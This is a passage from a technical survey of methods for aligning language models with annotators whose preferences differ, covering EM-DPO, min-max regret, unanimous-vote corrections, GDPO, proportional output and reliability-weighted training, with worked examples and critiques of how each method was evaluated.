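| First (30% of people) | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Its opposite (30%) | 51.2% | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
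| Third (40%) | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Training on choices among three options improved accuracy for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what DPO achieved when the personalities were known. Some of the gain may come from extra information, since each choice of the best of three provides two comparisons. The scoring also favours EM-DPO, because for each personality the researchers reported the result of whichever model in the collection did best on that personality's test data.

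The other test simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, using national opinion surveys. Each simulated person answered 32 questions. EM-DPO's average accuracy across the countries was 73.5%, against 73.0% for ordinary DPO. Its accuracy was about three points higher for Britain, the smallest group, and almost two points lower for Indonesia. The test used new simulated people and new wordings, but the questions and countries were the same as in training. In the personality test, every prompt was a paraphrase of one instruction, so it provides little evidence about transfer to new kinds of prompt.

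A collection of models is useful only if the developer can tell which one suits a user. When the developer can't tell, Chidambaram and colleagues train a single model to minimise the largest regret across the types. A type's regret is how much lower its average score is with the shared model than with its own. A practical version repeatedly measures the regrets, gives more weight to the types with the largest ones and continues DPO training.

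In the 60:40 example, suppose each person scores their favourite at 1, their least favourite at 0 and C at 0.7. Always answering A leaves the minority with a regret of 1. An even mixture of A and B leaves both groups with 0.5, and always answering C leaves both with 0.3. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the rule would select C. It would also select C if the split were 99:1, because it doesn't take group size into account.

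This rule reduced the largest regret from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73 on the survey data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data. These regrets come from the scores of models that EM-DPO itself trained, so they don't show how real members of each group would judge the answers.

### Average utility with information about annotators

DPO ranks responses by average preference rather than average utility, and no method can fix this using anonymous pairs alone. Shirali and colleagues therefore studied how much information about annotators a developer needs. They also argue for maximising average utility, because a person's choices reveal their utilities only up to an added constant. These unknown constants don't affect which response has the highest average utility, but they can affect which response maximises the utility of the least satisfied person. Min-max regret also avoids this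 problem, because subtracting two of the same person's utilities cancels the constant.

With at least two labels from each annotator, a developer can make an approximate correction. Let $h$ be the difference between two responses in average utility and $V$ the variance of that difference across people. The share of people choosing the better response is then roughly

$$\sigma(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

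DPO uses only the first term. The second term accounts for varied tastes, which usually pull the vote towards 50:50. A separate model, used to estimate $V$, learns how often one person makes both of two given choices.

This correction favoured the right responses in an artificial setting with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user, all of them present in training. It doesn't solve the earlier example, where one person in ten finds a response offensive. That response wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO estimates that its average utility is 0.24 higher than the alternative's, when it is actually 0.6 lower. At the recommended strength, training from the reference model would raise the estimate to about 0.28, because the correction is based on the assumption that varied tastes make the estimated lead too small.

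If one member of every type labels every pair, exact recovery becomes possible. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. Write $\Delta_u$ for how much more utility type $u$ gets from response 2 than from response 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous vote favours response 2 are

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

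The exponent is the average difference in utility multiplied by the number of types, so DPO learns this average if its margin is multiplied by the same number.

The method works because people with weak preferences often choose against them, while people with strong ones rarely do. If all ten people in the offensive-response example label each pair, unanimous votes favour the inoffensive response about 400 to 1, but only about one pair in 6,400 gets a unanimous vote. If people always chose the response they preferred, no vote on a divided pair would be unanimous, and the method would learn nothing about that pair.

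Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types of annotator, any loss that works directly on the language model and reliably reaches the average-utility optimum must ignore every pair on which annotators disagree. A developer can use all the data by training a reward model for each type, relabelling the pairs using the models' average scores, and then running DPO. This requires knowing each annotator's type.

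The researchers tested the unanimous-vote method on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. On test pairs, the trained Llama-3-8B model agreed with the true average utility 71.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. The test used held-out pairs but no new types of people. It also didn't measure the method's main drawback, because the researchers redrew the three simulated votes on each pair until all three matched.

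### Modelling the beliefs within a group

Average utility still leads to one ranking of responses. Yao and colleagues instead wanted a model whose answers vary as much as opinions do within a group. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), makes the model state a belief before it responds. For a question about climate policy, the belief might be "somewhat good job", followed by a response that argues for it. The probability of a response $y$ is therefore

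$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\,p(y \mid b, x)$$

where $b$ is the belief. One part of the loss moves the model's belief probabilities towards the group's actual shares. The other part is DPO with the belief included in the prompt, so a response that expresses the belief is preferred to one that doesn't. Labels from people with different beliefs no longer contradict each other, much as in paired fine-tuning on opposed attitudes. The difference is that the model chooses the belief itself, in proportion to the population, and the user doesn't have to specify one.

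GDPO came closer to national opinion than preferred-only training or DPO in all three countries tested. With Pythia-2.8B, its distance from US public opinion was 0.068, compared with 0.122 for preferred-only training and 0.352 for DPO. Reward margins rose for both majority and minority opinions. When the researchers trained with each part of the loss separately, the belief part closed most of the gap, while the DPO part did not.

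Even if a model's stated beliefs match the target mixture, its responses may not express them. GPT-4o judged that only 58% of the Pythia model's responses on American opinion contained the belief the model had just stated, compared with 47% after preferred-only training. Users may therefore see a different mixture of opinions from the one the distance measures.

The method also needs a list of possible beliefs, the belief behind each response and the share of people who hold each belief. Yao and colleagues had these for survey questions and for Amazon film reviews, where the star rating served as the belief. GDPO again matched the distribution best on the reviews, which real people had written. Ordinary preference data lacks these labels. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring them from the text, but a developer would still need to know whether each inferred belief was what the annotator thought.

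Each GDPO model represents one group, and the tests didn't include unfamiliar groups. Many test prompts were probably rewordings of survey questions from training, or were about films in the training data. The experiments therefore don't show whether GDPO can estimate how opinion divides on a question that no survey has included.

### Population shares inferred from pairs

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to represent groups in proportion to their size without any information about annotators. This seems to contradict the limit on anonymous pairs, but their method calculates only the largest share that each group could have. If 60% of people prefer A to C, then C can be the favourite of at most 40%. The upper bound for response $i$ is its lowest share of the vote against any rival,

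$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j)$$

and the trained model should produce each response in proportion to its bound. The 60:40 example shows why bounds are the most that pairs can provide. Every population in the next table produces the same pairwise data.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites if 60% rank A-C-B and 40% rank B-C-A | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Favourites if 40% rank A-B-C, 20% A-C-B and 40% C-B-A | 60% | 0% | 40% |
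| Favourites if all rank A-C-B, with 40% errors | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Upper bound $u_i$ | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Output of the trained model | 42.9% | 28.6% | 28.6% |

The output is a compromise between the possible populations. If all the labels are sincere, every group gets at least $1/\sum_i u_i$ of its proportional share, which is 71% here. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true shares can't be recovered from pairwise comparisons. They prove that with $M$ possible responses, no method using only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share in all populations, which is a fifth when there are ten responses.

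The method assumes that every label reflects a real ranking, so in the error-prone population it would produce B 28.6% of the time, although B is everyone's last choice. Noise-robust losses can make the opposite mistake and treat a real minority preference as error.

Proportionality also lowers the win rate. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF won 77.8% of comparisons against a random choice of film but gave zero probability to at least one group's favourite. The proportional method won 59.9%, and the worst-served group got almost half of its proportional share. A further setting gradually shifts the output towards responses with high bounds, which raises the win rate and lowers proportionality.

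The method also makes it harder for a group to gain influence by misreporting its rankings. A group with share $w$ can't raise its favourite above $(1+w)/2$ of the output, no matter how it votes.

Results with a language model were less clear. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on GPT-4.1's labels for groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles.

| Data | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, DPO | Worst-served group's fraction of its share, proportional method | Same, DPO |
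|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The proportional method helped the worst-served group on colours and style but made almost no difference on expertise. On colours, it also greatly lowered the win rate. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker trade-off between win rate and proportionality on expertise and style largely to noise from GPT-4.1, which also had to classify the model's answers. All three language-model tests used simulated people, and the results don't separate familiar prompts from new ones. The colour data had only ten questions, so it couldn't test transfer to other subjects.

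### Weighting annotators by reliability

When several identified people label each pair, a developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is. Huang and colleagues assume that every pair has a hidden true preference. Their method alternates between inferring the true preferences from the votes and estimating how often each annotator reports them correctly. It trains on the inferred preference and gives a pair less weight if reliable annotators disagree about it. If $H$ is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, the weight is

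$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh\big((1-H)/\lambda\big) + 1\big]$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. The weight is never below one half, so a divided pair still pushes the model towards the inferred winner. The votes on the losing side make the push weaker but never add one in the other direction.

The estimated reliability measures agreement with other people, so it can underweight a consistent minority. Suppose three annotators always prefer short answers, two always prefer long ones, and every pair contrasts a short answer with a long one. Ignoring ties and starting from the majority vote, the method would treat the minority as always wrong and reduce their reliability to zero. The weighted vote would then count as unanimous, and each pair would get nearly full weight. This effect is smaller if the groups usually agree. If they differ on only a fifth of pairs,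 the minority's reliability would be about 80%, and its share of a three-to-two vote would fall only from 40% to 35%.

Huang and colleagues report better results than standard baselines on alignment benchmarks. But we can't tell from a single benchmark score whether the annotators with low weights would agree that the model had improved.

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) keeps more of the disagreement by training towards a probability instead of a single winner. If the combined judgement favours A with strength 0.6, DPO's usual loss is applied with A as the winner at weight 0.6 and with B as the winner at weight 0.4, so the model settles at an implied preference of 60% for A. But its method of combining judgements can still penalise dissent. It first estimates a consensus, giving no weight to annotators far from it. If three annotators call A clearly better and two call B clearly better,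 the two get no weight at this stage. The next stage weights all five by how close they are to the consensus, so the two may regain some influence, depending on the settings.

The evaluation used 200 high-agreement and 200 high-disagreement pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which contain conflicting human judgements. On the high-disagreement pairs, a model scored best if it gave each response a probability of 50%. This score measures whether the model avoids taking sides, but it would penalise a model that correctly learned a 70:30 split. The evaluation also didn't test the model on annotators whose judgements were absent from training.

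Showing annotators the same comparison more than once would measure their reliability more fairly than checking whether they agree with the consensus. A developer could then give less weight to annotators who guess without also giving less weight to those who disagree with the majority but answer consistently.
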